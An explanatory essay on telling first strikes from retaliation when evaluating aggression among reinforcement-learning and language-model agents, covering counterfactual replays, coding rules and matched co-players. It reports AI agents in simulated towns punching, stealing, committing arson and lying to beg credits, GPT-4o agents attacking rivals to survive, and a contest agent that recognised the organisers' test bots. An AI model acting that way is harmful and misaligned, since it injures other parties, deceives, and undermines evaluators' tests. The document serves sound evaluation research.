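# Telling first strikes from retaliation in tests of learned aggression between AI agents

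## Why an attack count does not show who started the fight

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared world. Each agent receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, such as collecting food, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. When agents compete for the same things, some learn to harm others by firing a beam that takes a rival out of the game, stealing from it, or exploiting it when it cooperates. Agents that run on large language models and choose their actions by reasoning in text do similar things in simulated societies. Anyone who plans to use such an agent among unfamiliar agents needs to know whether it attacks unprovoked or only retaliates.

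Researchers usually measure aggression between agents by counting attacks. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes pairs of agents trained on a game called Gathering. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a set number of frames. Firing earns no points itself; its only use is to gain time alone with the apples. The paper defines aggressiveness as the number of beam uses divided by the time both agents were in play. After 40 million training steps, this rate was high where apples were scarce or removals were long, and lower where apples were plentiful and removals were short.

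Measuring how often agents fire their beams is a reasonable way to study how scarcity leads to conflict, but it reveals little about who started a given fight. Leibo and colleagues reduced Gathering to a two-by-two game in which an agent either cooperates (leaves its rival alone) or defects (attacks). In most cases where this game was a social dilemma, it was a prisoner's dilemma. With their illustrative payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its victim gets 0. An agent can therefore defect out of greed, to get 4 instead of 3 by attacking a peaceful rival, or out of fear, to avoid getting 0 instead of 1 by staying peaceful beside an attacker. In Gathering, two aggressive agents typically take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fires has none. As a result, an agent that attacks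 a peaceful neighbour and one that only fires back can end up with the same beam-use rate.

The problem also arises with language-model agents. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns of ten agents for fifteen days and tallied every successful punch, theft and act of arson. In the town where xAI's Grok model ran all ten agents, Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor punched back within the same minute, which added two to the tally. In a town with a mix of models, an agent named Kade, running on Anthropic's Claude, committed three violations in 4,122 actions. It intimidated an agent named Flora once and stole from it twice, all after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the town library twice each.

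Akkil and colleagues recognise Kade's acts as retaliatory, but they also read them as "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct shifts with the norms of the population around it. In the town where Claude ran every agent, Kade had committed no violations. But nobody in that town punched, stole or burned anything, so an agent with a fixed habit of answering attacks would have had nothing to answer. Its count would rise from zero to three on moving to the mixed town without any change in the agent. The fall among Grok-backed agents, whose violation rate was 4.6% in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, could partly have the same source. Chains of retaliation ran through the all-Grok town from the first day, and every link added to the count. (The mixed town had its arsonists too, so this is unlikely to be the whole story.)

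An attack rate also doesn't distinguish between attacks made for different reasons. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents side by side with little energy and no source of more, and let them share or attack. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. The paper prints two examples of agents' written reasoning. In one, an agent decides to attack because its neighbour had not replied to a message. In the other, the agent notes that its neighbour "has already attacked me".

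### Testing among strangers

The standard way to test a trained agent with unfamiliar agents comes from the Melting Pot test suite. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced the suite. The agents under test, called focal players, first train in a given environment. The evaluator then switches learning off and puts them in the same environment with background players they have never met. Since the map and rules are the same, any change in the focal players' results comes from the background players.

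Here, the focal agent is the trained agent whose behaviour is under test. A co-player is any other agent in the episode, and the evaluator usually controls its behaviour. A held-out test uses co-players the focal agent never met in training, and a frozen policy is a decision rule with learning switched off. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to language-model agents that negotiate and organise in plain text, so the design does not depend on beams and apples.

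Testing with new co-players is especially important for aggression. An agent whose training partners all shot back may have learned not to attack them, so its training record will look peaceful. It may behave very differently with a co-player that never shoots.

Melting Pot was built to compare learning algorithms, and its main score is the average reward of the focal players. Its designers suggest also tracking the background players' reward, which would show whether a newcomer had made them worse off, but not whether they had provoked it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an environment in which players grow berries and carry a beam that freezes any player it hits for 25 steps. A player hit again within 50 steps is removed and loses 10 points. Players can use the beam "either as a punishment mechanism or as a way to compete over berries", and a count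 of beam hits does not distinguish between these uses.

### First strikes, retaliation and punishment

The definitions needed to sort attacks all start from provocation, which is an act by a co-player that harms the focal agent and that the focal agent can observe. A theft the agent cannot notice harms it but is not a provocation.

A first strike is a harmful act against a co-player that has not provoked the focal agent. For example, the focal agent might remove a nearby co-player that is picking apples and has never fired.

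A pre-emptive strike is a first strike that the agent makes because it expects an attack. For example, a neighbour turns to face the focal agent, and the focal agent fires before the neighbour can. When the agent is a small neural network, "expects" is shorthand for having learned to fire when a rival turns to face it, because in training that turn tended to come just before a hit.

An agent retaliates when it harms a co-player and would not have done so without that co-player's earlier provocation. For example, a neighbour shoots the focal agent, and the focal agent shoots back when it would otherwise have kept picking apples.

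An agent punishes another when it harms that agent in response to its conduct, even if the conduct did not harm the punisher. For example, the focal agent might see one neighbour rob another and freeze the thief.

Punishment and retaliation overlap. The review *Human and nonhuman norms* distinguishes second-party punishment, by the individual harmed, from third-party punishment, by bystanders. Chimpanzees punish those who steal from them, but in laboratory experiments they have not punished thefts from others. Biologists often define punishment more narrowly. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) starts from a classic definition by Clutton-Brock and Parker with three parts: one individual cheats, the victim temporarily lowers its own payoff to reduce the cheat's, and the cheat then behaves more cooperatively towards the punisher. The wider definition above deliberately leaves out the third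 part, because an evaluator should measure whether harming an offender improves its conduct, not assume it in the definition.

The clause that does most of the work is "would not have occurred without" in the definition of retaliation. An attack that comes after a provocation need not come because of it. Suppose an agent fires every 25 steps whatever happens around it. In a rough neighbourhood most of its shots will follow a hit, and anyone reading the log will be tempted to call them replies. To find out, one has to know what the agent would have done had the neighbour held its fire, and the log of a single episode cannot contain that. An evaluator who controls the co-player can run both versions. (Deciding which events count as attacks and provocations in the first place takes rules of its own.)

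### Four agents with the same average

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator pairs each of four agents with three co-players in turn: one that never attacks, one that attacks once and then stops, and one that keeps attacking. Each agent's policy is frozen, and the evaluator records its attacks per 100 steps.

| Focal agent | Co-player never attacks | Co-player attacks once | Co-player keeps attacking | Average |
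|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 0 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Indiscriminate attacker | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Predator on the defenceless | 9 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge-holder | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

These agents are equally aggressive by average attack count, but the retaliator never attacks first. It answers each attack with one of its own, and its eleven attacks per 100 steps are all against a co-player that keeps attacking. Some of those eleven may be self-defence, since an attacker that is out of the game cannot shoot.

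The indiscriminate attacker fires at the same rate whatever the co-player does. Some of its four attacks on the co-player that fires once will come after that shot, but they are not retaliation, because the agent attacks just as often when the co-player never fires.

The predator is the most dangerous of the four to a peaceful stranger, making nine first strikes per 100 steps. The rate is three when the co-player has attacked it once, and zero when the co-player keeps attacking. An evaluator who tested it only against aggressive opponents, expecting hard cases to bring out bad behaviour, would record no first strikes.

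The grudge-holder, like the retaliator, does not attack peaceful co-players. But the middle column shows that after a single attack it strikes back at the same rate as it does under an endless series of them. An evaluator with only the two outer columns would see 0 and 6 for the grudge-holder and 0 and 11 for the retaliator, and would conclude that the grudge-holder was milder.

The four averages are equal only because the three co-players have equal weight, and other weights produce other rankings. If 80% of episodes have a peaceful co-player and 10% have each of the others, the predator averages 7.5 attacks per 100 steps, the indiscriminate attacker 4, and the retaliator and grudge-holder 1.2 each. If instead 80% of episodes have the persistent attacker, the retaliator has the highest average at 8.9, followed by the grudge-holder at 5.4, the indiscriminate attacker at 4, and the predator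 at 1.2. The agents are the same in both cases, so an overall attack rate depends partly on which co-players the evaluator chose. In a simulated town, where nobody chose the co-players, the rate is hard to interpret.

### Punishing for a purpose and valuing the harm

Whether an agent struck first or struck back matters even when the harm is the same, partly because people want some agents to strike back. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), write that agents should sometimes punish others for uncooperative behaviour. An agent that never does so is easy to exploit. In Gathering, for example, a player that never fires never gets the apples to itself. Smith and colleagues found language-model agents particularly weak in scenarios that called for enforcing norms. A developer who trained an agent only to reduce its total number of attacks would discourage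 retaliation as much as first strikes, and might produce an agent that any other can exploit.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton want to prevent spite, which they define as a preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating what other agents want, held for its own sake. Vengefulness is one form of spite, in which the agent values harming those it perceives to have wronged it or broken a norm. An agent that punishes for instrumental reasons, by contrast, harms an offender to get something further, such as better behaviour next time. A spiteful agent counts an opponent's losses in a fight as gains, so a fight that ruins both sides is less of a deterrent and a settlement is less attractive. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor similarly says that evaluators must distinguish punitiveness, the tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments, from norm enforcement and deterrence.

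Ordinary training may do little to remove excessive punishment. Macé and colleagues give the example of a "grim trigger", a strategy of cooperating until the first offence and punishing ever after. If every agent in training adopts it, nobody offends, so the punishment never happens and training does not discourage its harshness. The grudge-holder in the table fits this description. It would not attack copies of itself, and its severity would become visible only when an unfamiliar agent hit it once, perhaps by accident.

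Even so, the table does not show why an agent attacked. In a game like Gathering, the predator's nine first strikes may just be a way to get apples, even though they look malicious. Evolutionary biologists face the same problem. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, re-examined mathematical models that seemed to show indiscriminate spite evolving, and found that the actor in those models gained from the harm it did, which makes the harm selfish. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* attributes the rarity of accepted cases of evolved spite partly to how hard it is to show that a harmful act could not benefit the actor later.

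The motive for retaliation is no easier to identify. One agent might produce the retaliator's 0, 1 and 11 because driving off an attacker protects its apples, and another because training has left it with a preference for the attacker's loss. Evidence about people suggests that the second possibility should be taken seriously. A review that Macé and colleagues cite reports that players in economic games take revenge even when they know they will never meet the offender again, so deterrence cannot be their only reason. Behaviour alone may not reveal the motive, and Macé and colleagues say that good tests for spite are still missing. They suggest, among other things, using alignment tools to examine the reasoning behind a punishment.

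## Deciding what counts as an attack and as a provocation

To separate first strikes from retaliation, an evaluator needs rules for which events in an episode's record count as attacks or provocations. Changing the rules can relabel an aggressor as a victim even when the agent's behaviour stays the same, so it is safest to write them down before seeing any results.

### Harm, property and territory

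The simplest way to define harm is to list the harmful actions. The list behind Akkil and colleagues' tally in Emergence World leaves out threats, which agents make with a separate intimidation tool. They report three violations by Kade, the Claude agent that turned on Flora, but one was a threat, so the tally would count only two. The list also leaves out lies. The researchers checked agents' statements against the record of credits, the town's currency, and confirmed 18 lies of one kind in the otherwise peaceful all-Claude town, where agents begged for credits by pleading poverty when they still had some. No other town had as many.

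If the list of acts that count as attacks is too short, an agent that finds an unlisted way to do harm will look peaceful. Defining harm purely by its effects is too broad, because eating an apple leaves less for everyone, so any forager would count as an attacker. A workable compromise is to list the acts whose main use is to hurt or rob another agent, and to measure the co-player's losses separately. The definition also needs a rule for failed attempts. If only hits count, an agent that aims badly will look peaceful, but if every shot counts, an agent that fires into empty space will look violent. Leibo and colleagues counted every use of the beam in Gathering, while Akkil and colleagues left out failed attempts.

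It is harder to decide whether taking resources is a provocation. If eating a shared apple counts, nearly every attack in a world with scarce apples follows a provocation, and the results show almost no first strikes. If taking things never counts, an agent that defends berries it planted is classed as the aggressor. A reasonable rule is to count taking as a provocation only when another agent holds or has produced the resource. Entering territory does no harm by itself, so an attack on an intruder is a first strike, perhaps a pre-emptive one, unless the occupant loses something because of the entry. Breaking a norm without hurting the focal agent is also not a provocation, though agents may punish it.

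Researchers who study wars face the same choice. In *Mostly Deterred*, Abrahams, Berman and colleagues (2020) coded more than 16,000 Palestinian projectile launches and more than 8,000 Israeli airstrikes from 2007 to 2014, and found that militants in Gaza began 91% of the episodes of violence. They counted only projectiles and airstrikes, but they point out that the blockade of Gaza, the withholding of tax revenues and the digging of tunnels into Israel are non-violent acts that might plausibly provoke attacks. The 91% is therefore the share of episodes in which militants fired first after a lull, and a researcher who coded the blockade as a provocation would get a different figure.

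### Who saw it, and for how long it counts

The evaluator should check the input the focal agent received to see whether it could observe a provocation. An agent in a grid world may see only the area around it, and a language-model agent knows of an event only if the event appears in its prompt or in something it can look up. Suppose a co-player robs the focal agent's store while the agent is away. The agent runs short of food and attacks the first neighbour it meets, which happens to be the thief. The agent would not have attacked without the theft, but it attacked because it was short of food and would have attacked any neighbour.

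The agent must also be able to tell who was responsible. In Emergence World, the theft tool's description includes a warning that the victim and anyone nearby will know who the thief is, but the arson tool's description has no such warning. If the victim of a fire blames the wrong neighbour and attacks it, the attack is a first strike. It is worth recording separately as a mistake, because an agent that misidentifies attackers needs a different remedy from one that knowingly attacks innocent neighbours.

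How long after a provocation an attack can count as retaliation depends on the agent's memory. A small network that receives only the current frame cannot respond to a hit from 100 steps ago, while a language-model agent with stored memories can retaliate days later. If this window is too short, delayed retaliation looks like a first strike, and if it is too long, almost every attack after the first looks like retaliation.

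Abrahams and colleagues based their window on reports that tied a reprisal to a particular earlier attack. In those reports, both sides nearly always struck back within 48 hours, so the researchers treated two days of quiet as the end of an episode. They then checked that their main results held with 7 and 14 days. With a trained agent, an evaluator can measure the delay directly by provoking the agent and counting the steps until its attack rate returns to its usual level.

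### Volleys, ties and bystanders

A burst of five shots can be counted as one attack or as five. Abrahams and colleagues counted up to five projectiles as one barrage if they were launched at the same time. Akkil and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used a language model to flag deception. An agent that told the same lie to five neighbours received five flags, and the 29 flags in the all-Claude town came from about six episodes. Without grouping, an agent with a fast weapon looks more aggressive than one with a slow weapon, and a five-shot volley in answer to a single shot looks like a fivefold escalation. Groups can also be too broad. The longest episode in the Gaza data lasted almost 130 days, and knowing who fired first does little to show who kept the fighting going. An evaluator can avoid both problems by recording the number of groups and the number of hits in each.

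When two agents fire on the same step, neither is responding to the other's shot, because each chose its action before it could see the other's. Both shots are first strikes unless an earlier provocation still counts. The software will still log them one after the other, so an evaluator who treats log order as the order of events will classify the second agent listed as retaliating. The rule for retaliation should require a gap between provocation and response at least as long as the agent's reaction time.

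Some shots hit bystanders, and these hits belong in a separate category from both first strikes and retaliation. They are not retaliation, because the bystander did not provoke anyone. Coding them as retaliation whenever the focal agent was under attack would excuse an agent that fires in all directions after one provocation, while counting them all as deliberate first strikes would make an agent that defends itself with a wide beam appear to attack unprovoked. The evaluator can repeat the episode with the bystander standing elsewhere to see whether the agent's aim follows the bystander.

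### Two definitions of retaliation

Under a temporal definition, an attack is retaliation if its victim provoked the focal agent within the chosen window. This definition requires only a log, so it is easy to apply and works even for towns and wars that nobody can rerun. However, if the victim happened to strike first, it counts the attack as retaliation even when the agent would have attacked anyway, which makes the agent look more restrained than it is.

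The definition of retaliation given earlier is counterfactual, since it turns on what would have happened without the provocation. To apply it, the evaluator returns to the moment just before the provocation, replaces it with a harmless act, and lets the episode run again. The amount of retaliation is the difference in expected harm:

R(s) = E[H | do(provocation), s] − E[H | do(no provocation), s]

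Here s is the saved state of the episode just before the provocation. H is the harm that the focal agent does to the co-player within a fixed window afterwards, and E is the average over many random seeds (the numbers that fix every chance event in a run). The notation do(...) marks something the evaluator makes happen, not something that is only observed in the record. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses this notation for interventions.

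The two definitions give different results for an agent that has learned to drive off anyone who comes near its apples. Suppose a co-player walks up and hits this agent at step 100, and the agent hits the co-player at step 106. By the temporal definition, this is retaliation. The evaluator then restores the state at step 99 and runs the next 50 steps under 200 seeds, once with the co-player's hit and once without it. The agent hits the co-player 1.6 times on average in the first set of runs and 1.5 times in the second, so R is 0.1, and nearly all of the harm would have happened without the co-player's hit.

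R can also be negative. The predator in the earlier table made six fewer attacks per 100 steps on a co-player that attacked once than on one that never attacked. Any attacks it made after the provocation would still count as retaliation under the temporal definition, even though the provocation reduced its attacks overall.

The replay should use the same seed for both versions of an episode. Otherwise a difference between them may come from luck, such as an apple that happened to grow beside the co-player. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to training. It compares the outcome of an agent's action with the outcome another action would have had under the same randomness, and proves conditions under which the comparison is unbiased and less noisy. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents that could account for the particular random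 noise in an episode earned more than agents that could not, but only when that noise could affect the right answer. Similarly, fixing the seed helps an evaluator only when chance affects the outcome. The evaluator still needs many seeds, because one matched pair shows only what happened under one seed.

Reusing a seed does not always keep the two versions of an episode comparable. If both agents and the apples draw from a single stream of random numbers, an agent that is out of the game for a while may draw fewer of them, which shifts every later draw. The two versions soon differ in ways that have nothing to do with the provocation. Giving each agent and each part of the environment its own stream, with a fixed draw for every step, prevents this. *Competitive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Thinking* (2019) describes the broader difficulty of recreating a complex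 environment so that every agent behaves exactly as it did before. Frozen policies and scripted co-players remove much of this difficulty. A good check is to replay the episode with the provocation left in and confirm that it matches the original.

The counterfactual definition also has weaknesses. Suppose two co-players hit the focal agent on the same step, and either hit would have been enough to make it fire at both. Removing one hit changes nothing, so R is zero for each and neither seems to have provoked the attack. The evaluator has to remove the hits separately and then together. If a provocation only brings forward an attack that would have happened anyway, a short window makes the attack look like retaliation. And if a hit puts the focal agent out of action, R may be negative because the agent had less time to shoot. The evaluator can correct for the lost time by dividing harm by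 the time both agents were in play, as Leibo and colleagues did with beam use.

### Coding the Emergence World logs

Akkil and colleagues logged every action in their simulated towns and report the first 90 minutes of violence in the all-Grok town. The same ten characters appear in every town, but the models running them differ. Flora runs on Grok in the all-Grok town, while the Flora who burned Kade's home runs on Google's Gemini. The table treats each attacker in turn as the focal agent, counts threats as harm, and includes only the acts Akkil and colleagues describe.

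| Act | Temporal definition | Counterfactual definition |
|---|---|---|
| All-Grok town, 18:25: Blackbox punches Anchor, saying "Pay for that" | First strike | Unknown, since an earlier act by Anchor may have caused it |
| 18:25: Anchor punches Blackbox | Retaliation | Unknown, since Anchor may have been ready to fight anyway |
| 19:33: Flora threatens Anchor over tax and "stagnant pitches" | First strike | First strike, unless Anchor had harmed Flora earlier |
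| 19:38: Flora steals Anchor's credits | First strike | First strike, unless Anchor had harmed Flora earlier |
| 19:38: Anchor calls Flora a thief and threatens it | Retaliation | Probably retaliation, since the threat is a demand for repayment |
| Mixed town, day 10: Kade threatens Flora after the fires | Retaliation, if the window is long enough | Probably retaliation |
| Mixed town, afterwards: Kade steals from Flora twice | Retaliation, if the window is long enough | Uncertain, since theft also pays |

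Anchor's punch is the best example of an attack that might have happened without provocation. Anchor's role was "conflict mediator", but its instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggested physical confrontations as one way to do so. Every agent's prompt also listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore influence, one of four needs that agents had to maintain, while warning that physical violence was criminal. An agent with these instructions could easily have punched someone that evening without being hit first. But the Anchor in the all-Claude town had the same role and never punched anyone, so the instructions alone do not explain the punch. The log puts both punches in the same minute, so their times do not show whether Anchor was retaliating. Anchor's words, "Back for more?", could refer to Blackbox's punch or to an older quarrel.

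The evidence that Kade retaliated is stronger. Kade's threat to Flora was explicitly about the fires, and accused Flora of burning 27 buildings in all. It is tempting to treat the all-Claude town, where Kade broke no rules, as the replay with the provocation removed, but eight of the ten agents ran on different models there, and the fires were only one of many things that changed as a result. Kade's clean record there is also weak evidence, because it took only 1,826 actions. At its rate in the mixed town, one would expect about 1.3 violations in that many, and if violations occurred independently there would be none about a quarter of the time. (Rates computed from logs have other statistical biases too.)

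It is more helpful to compare Kade with Lovely, the other agent in the mixed town that ran on Claude. Lovely lived among the same violent neighbours and committed no violations. If the town's norms had weakened Claude's restraint in general, as the idea of normative drift suggests, Lovely might have been expected to commit violations too. The difference may therefore come from what Flora did to Kade. But the agents' roles could also explain it, since Lovely's was to build community and preserve its history, while Kade's was to take risks that other agents avoided.

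Kade's two thefts are harder to classify than its threat. Agents need credits to recharge their energy, and a thief takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten, so Kade had a reason to steal from anyone. It also had few lawful ways to respond. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a later paper that discusses the same simulation, describes a police station and a tool for reporting crimes, but reports had no effect and no crime was punished. We cannot tell from the log whether Kade would have stolen without the fires, whether one fire would have been enough, or whether the loss of its home mattered more to it than the loss of the library.

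A replay could answer these questions. Akkil and colleagues say that users can switch off the live weather, news and internet feeds to make runs repeatable, apart from variation in the language models. The evaluator would have to start the replay before the first fire at Kade's home. By day 10 the fires may be in Kade's stored memories, its notes on its relationship with Flora and other agents' conversations, so removing only the latest fire would leave the grievance in place. But if the replay starts days earlier, the versions with and without the fires could diverge for unrelated reasons, and the evaluator would need many runs of each. It would take less computation to copy Kade's prompt and memories from day 10, remove every mention of the fires from one copy, and sample Kade's next action towards Flora a few hundred times with each version. That would test how the fires affected Kade's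 decision that day, but not how they had changed the town.

### The punctuation problem

Blackbox said "Pay for that" as it threw the first recorded punch in the all-Grok town, so it may have thought it was hitting back. Bateson and Jackson (1964) called the difficulty of telling a first strike from retaliation the "punctuation of the sequence of events". Watzlawick, Beavin and Jackson discussed it in *Pragmatics of Human Communication* (1967), and Krimpedia's *Discrepant punctuation* reproduces the passage.

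Bateson and Jackson observed that experiments on learning usually involve exchanges so short that one act is clearly the stimulus and the next is the response. In a long exchange, every act is both a response to what came before and a stimulus for what comes after. They imagined a laboratory rat that claims to have trained the experimenter to give it food each time it presses the lever.

Watzlawick and his co-authors gave the example of a husband who withdraws and a wife who nags. If their acts alternate, his odd-numbered and hers even-numbered, he starts the story at act 2 and sees his withdrawal as a defence against her nagging. She starts it at act 1 and sees her nagging as a response to his withdrawal. *Rediscovering Interpersonal Punctuation* (2023) explains that people can accept the same events and still differ over which caused which.

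Experimental evidence suggests that people do this without meaning to. *He Who Cast the First Stone Probably Didn't* (Gilbert, 2006) describes a study by William Swann and colleagues in which pairs of volunteers played world leaders deciding whether to launch a nuclear strike. Afterwards the researchers showed them statements from the conversation and asked what had come just before and just after each. Volunteers remembered what had led to their own statements and how they had replied to their partner's.

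The temporal definition has the same problem. Once two agents are trading attacks, every attack follows one by the other agent, so both are retaliators and only the choice of starting point makes one of them the aggressor. The Gaza data show how much can depend on that choice. Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher, in *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, note that each side tends to see its own violence as purely a response. They statistically predicted each side's attacks from both sides' recent attacks and concluded that both retaliate. Abrahams and colleagues applied the same kind of method to their own data and got a similar result, which made the conflict look like a self-perpetuating cycle. When they split the same data into episodes separated by two days of quiet, 59% of the episodes consisted of projectiles from Gaza with no Israeli reply. They argue that the first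 method had linked attacks from separate, unrelated episodes.

An evaluator can test whether an act in a simulation is retaliation by removing the act before it. If act 5 doesn't happen without act 4, and act 4 doesn't happen without act 3, both parties are retaliating, and each is right about its own side of the exchange. Watzlawick and his co-authors considered shared conventions of punctuation no more or less accurate than other views of the same events, but that is too pessimistic for simulated agents, whose acts can be tested this way. The first act may be impossible to find in a marriage or a war, but a simulation has a definite beginning. The agents in Emergence World started with empty memories and neutral relationships, so whatever Blackbox wanted to punish Anchor for either happened in the few hours before 18:25 or did not happen at all. In a controlled test, the evaluator can start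 every episode from a fresh state and decide whether the co-player makes the first attack.

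## Building co-players that differ only in whether they attack

The co-players that never attack, attack once, or keep attacking should be the same in every other way. Otherwise the evaluator cannot tell which difference the focal agent responded to. If an attacker also takes most of the apples, the focal agent may attack it because of the apples. The focal agent may also attack a peaceful co-player that stands still, because it is easy to hit.

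Trained agents can be very sensitive to incidental differences between co-players. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents to fight simulated battles. Teams trained with two standard algorithms won almost every battle against the opponent they had trained with, but did far worse when the researchers changed its strategy. Teams that had trained against several strategies won about 60% of battles against those strategies and roughly 20% against new ones. An accidental difference between two test co-players could therefore affect the focal agent as much as an attack does.

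### What has to match

The co-players should look alike. In Territory, a group of Melting Pot games in which players earn reward by painting walls, each player has its own colour, so the evaluator can shuffle the colours between conditions. In Melting Pot's berry-growing game, a player takes on the colour of the berries it has just planted, so two co-players look alike only when they have last planted the same colour.

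The attacking and peaceful co-players should also move alike. An attacker has to come close to its victim and face it before firing. If the peaceful co-player keeps its distance, the conditions differ not only in attacks but also in how often the focal agent has another agent nearby. The peaceful co-player should make the same approaches without firing.

Finally, the co-players should compete equally for resources, at least until the first attack. After that the match cannot be exact, because an attack that puts the focal agent out of action leaves more for the attacker. Kim and colleagues used opponents that follow fixed rules throughout an episode but move in response to where the other team goes. With co-players like these, the evaluator should match the rules for moving and gathering and let the paths diverge after the attack. Replaying a recorded path would keep the movements identical,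 but the co-player would then walk up to apples that the focal agent had already eaten.

### Scripts, altered rewards and overridden actions

A programmer writes a scripted bot's rules, so whether it attacks can be a single setting. The scripted opponents in Kim and colleagues' battles have a setting for whether they shoot, and they move and choose targets by the same rules when it is off. Axelrod, an open-source library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, includes a strategy that lets the user set the number of defections in a row that trigger a response and the number of defections it makes in return. The strategy always defects if the first number is zero and always cooperates if the second is zero.

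The main worry about scripted co-players is that they may behave unlike anything the focal agent met in training, but they need not be weak competitors. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition in which teams submitted agents for four Melting Pot games, and the top-ranked entry was hard-coded. That entry could also tell its own side's players from the organisers' bots, which suggests that agents can recognise test co-players as such.

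Most of Melting Pot's bots learned their behaviour from altered rewards. For the suite's first version, Leibo and colleagues describe how a designer chooses a behaviour, trains a bot with rewards for the relevant events, and runs 10 to 30 episodes to check that the bot behaves as intended. Such bots are more likely to move and compete like the focal agent's training partners. But rewarding attacks also changes a bot's other behaviour. In King of the Hill, two teams fight over a central area. Agapiou and colleagues replaced the usual reward for some bots with one for zapping opponents while their team held the hill, and the bots learned to enter the enemy base and shoot players as they appeared. A peaceful bot trained on the usual reward would spend its time in a different part of the map.

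Agapiou and colleagues also use a method called Puppet. They train one network to pursue whichever of several goals it is given, switching the goal at random intervals. A short script then sets the goal during the game. For example, one of their bots cleans a river only when other players are cleaning it. An evaluator could build a peaceful bot and an attacker from the same network by adding one line to the attacker's script.

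Overriding a normal trained policy's action at a chosen step gives the closest match between co-players. Economists do this to test whether pricing algorithms punish rivals that undercut them. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, forces one trained algorithm to deviate from its usual price and compares the result with a run without the deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, force one of two frozen algorithms to change its price for one period, then let both play normally. With matched random seeds, the two runs are identical until the forced action, so nothing before it can explain a later difference between them.

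*Territory* suits overrides well. In the meltingpot-pz version, written for another software framework, firing the beam and painting a wall are separate actions, so the evaluator can force or block a shot without interfering with painting.

Overrides have three weaknesses:

- **Blocked shots can distort movement.** An aggressive policy whose shots are blocked may stand in front of a neighbour and keep trying to fire, because the neighbour never disappears. It is safer to add attacks to a peaceful policy than to remove them from an aggressive one.
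- **A forced shot can miss.** It hits only if the target is in range and in front of the shooter.
- **The focal agent may react to any unusual act.** Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a forced price cut led the rival to lower its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, but a forced price rise did so in 960. An evaluator who forces an attack in one condition should also force a harmless act at the same point in a control run.

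### What Melting Pot 2.0 supplies

In Territory, a painted wall begins to pay its owner once the paint has dried for 25 steps. A player hit twice by a beam is out for the rest of the episode, and its walls become free for others to claim. (In the suite's first version a single hit was enough, so the victim of one attack could never respond.)

Agapiou and colleagues provide three kinds of Territory bot. The first, an aggressor, received only the game's normal reward but trained beside agents that earned extra for zapping, so that it would learn to fight while still pursuing territory. It often invades its neighbours and takes their walls. The second bot does nothing. The third, found only in the five-player map Inside Out, claims a moderate amount of territory and mostly tolerates its neighbours, but sometimes defends itself when attacked.

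The suite's matrix games are built on classic two-choice games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Players collect tokens that stand for cooperating or defecting, then fire a beam at another player to compare tokens. The beam does no harm here, and defecting is the equivalent of an attack. The prisoner's dilemma version has the same payoffs as the earlier Gathering example, except that a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4. In the Chicken version, the peaceful choice is "dove" and the hostile one is "hawk".

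Some bots in these games always cooperate and others always defect. Some cooperate until they have met one, two or three defections, and then defect for the rest of the episode. Another cooperates for a while and then switches to defection whatever its partner does. (Others stop defecting once punished, which makes them useful for testing deterrence.)

| Co-player | Game | Nearest condition | Main problem |
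|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive bot | Territory | Never attacks | Doesn't move or claim walls |
| Tolerant neighbour | Territory: Inside Out | Never attacks | Sometimes fires back |
| Unconditional cooperator or dove | Matrix games | Never attacks | Uses up the cooperative tokens |
| Partner that turns hostile after one, two or three defections | Matrix games | Never attacks, until triggered | The focal agent's own conduct can change the condition |
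| Partner that cooperates, then switches to defection | Matrix games | Keeps attacking, after a peaceful start | Often mistaken for a single attack |
| Unconditional defector or hawk | Matrix games | Keeps attacking | No peaceful period to compare with |
| Aggressor | Territory | Keeps attacking | Also invades and claims more walls |

No bot in the table attacks exactly once.

### Where the supplied bots fall short

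In Territory, the inactive bot and the aggressor differ in almost everything, so comparing how a focal agent treats them is a poor test for first strikes. The inactive bot is a stationary target. It also leaves its share of the walls to others, so on the five-player map each of the other four players can have 25% more. A focal agent that fires less at the inactive bot may have enough territory already, and one that fires more may have noticed an easy target. Agapiou and colleagues point out that when all the other players are inactive, it can be rational to remove them at the start and claim everything. The suite's main score rewards this because it leaves out harm to background players.

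Resources cause a similar problem in the matrix games. When one focal agent joins seven unconditional cooperators, the cooperators often use up the cooperative tokens. The focal agent may then defect because there is little else to collect, and a careless evaluator would record a first strike against a peaceful group. The two-player versions reduce this problem.

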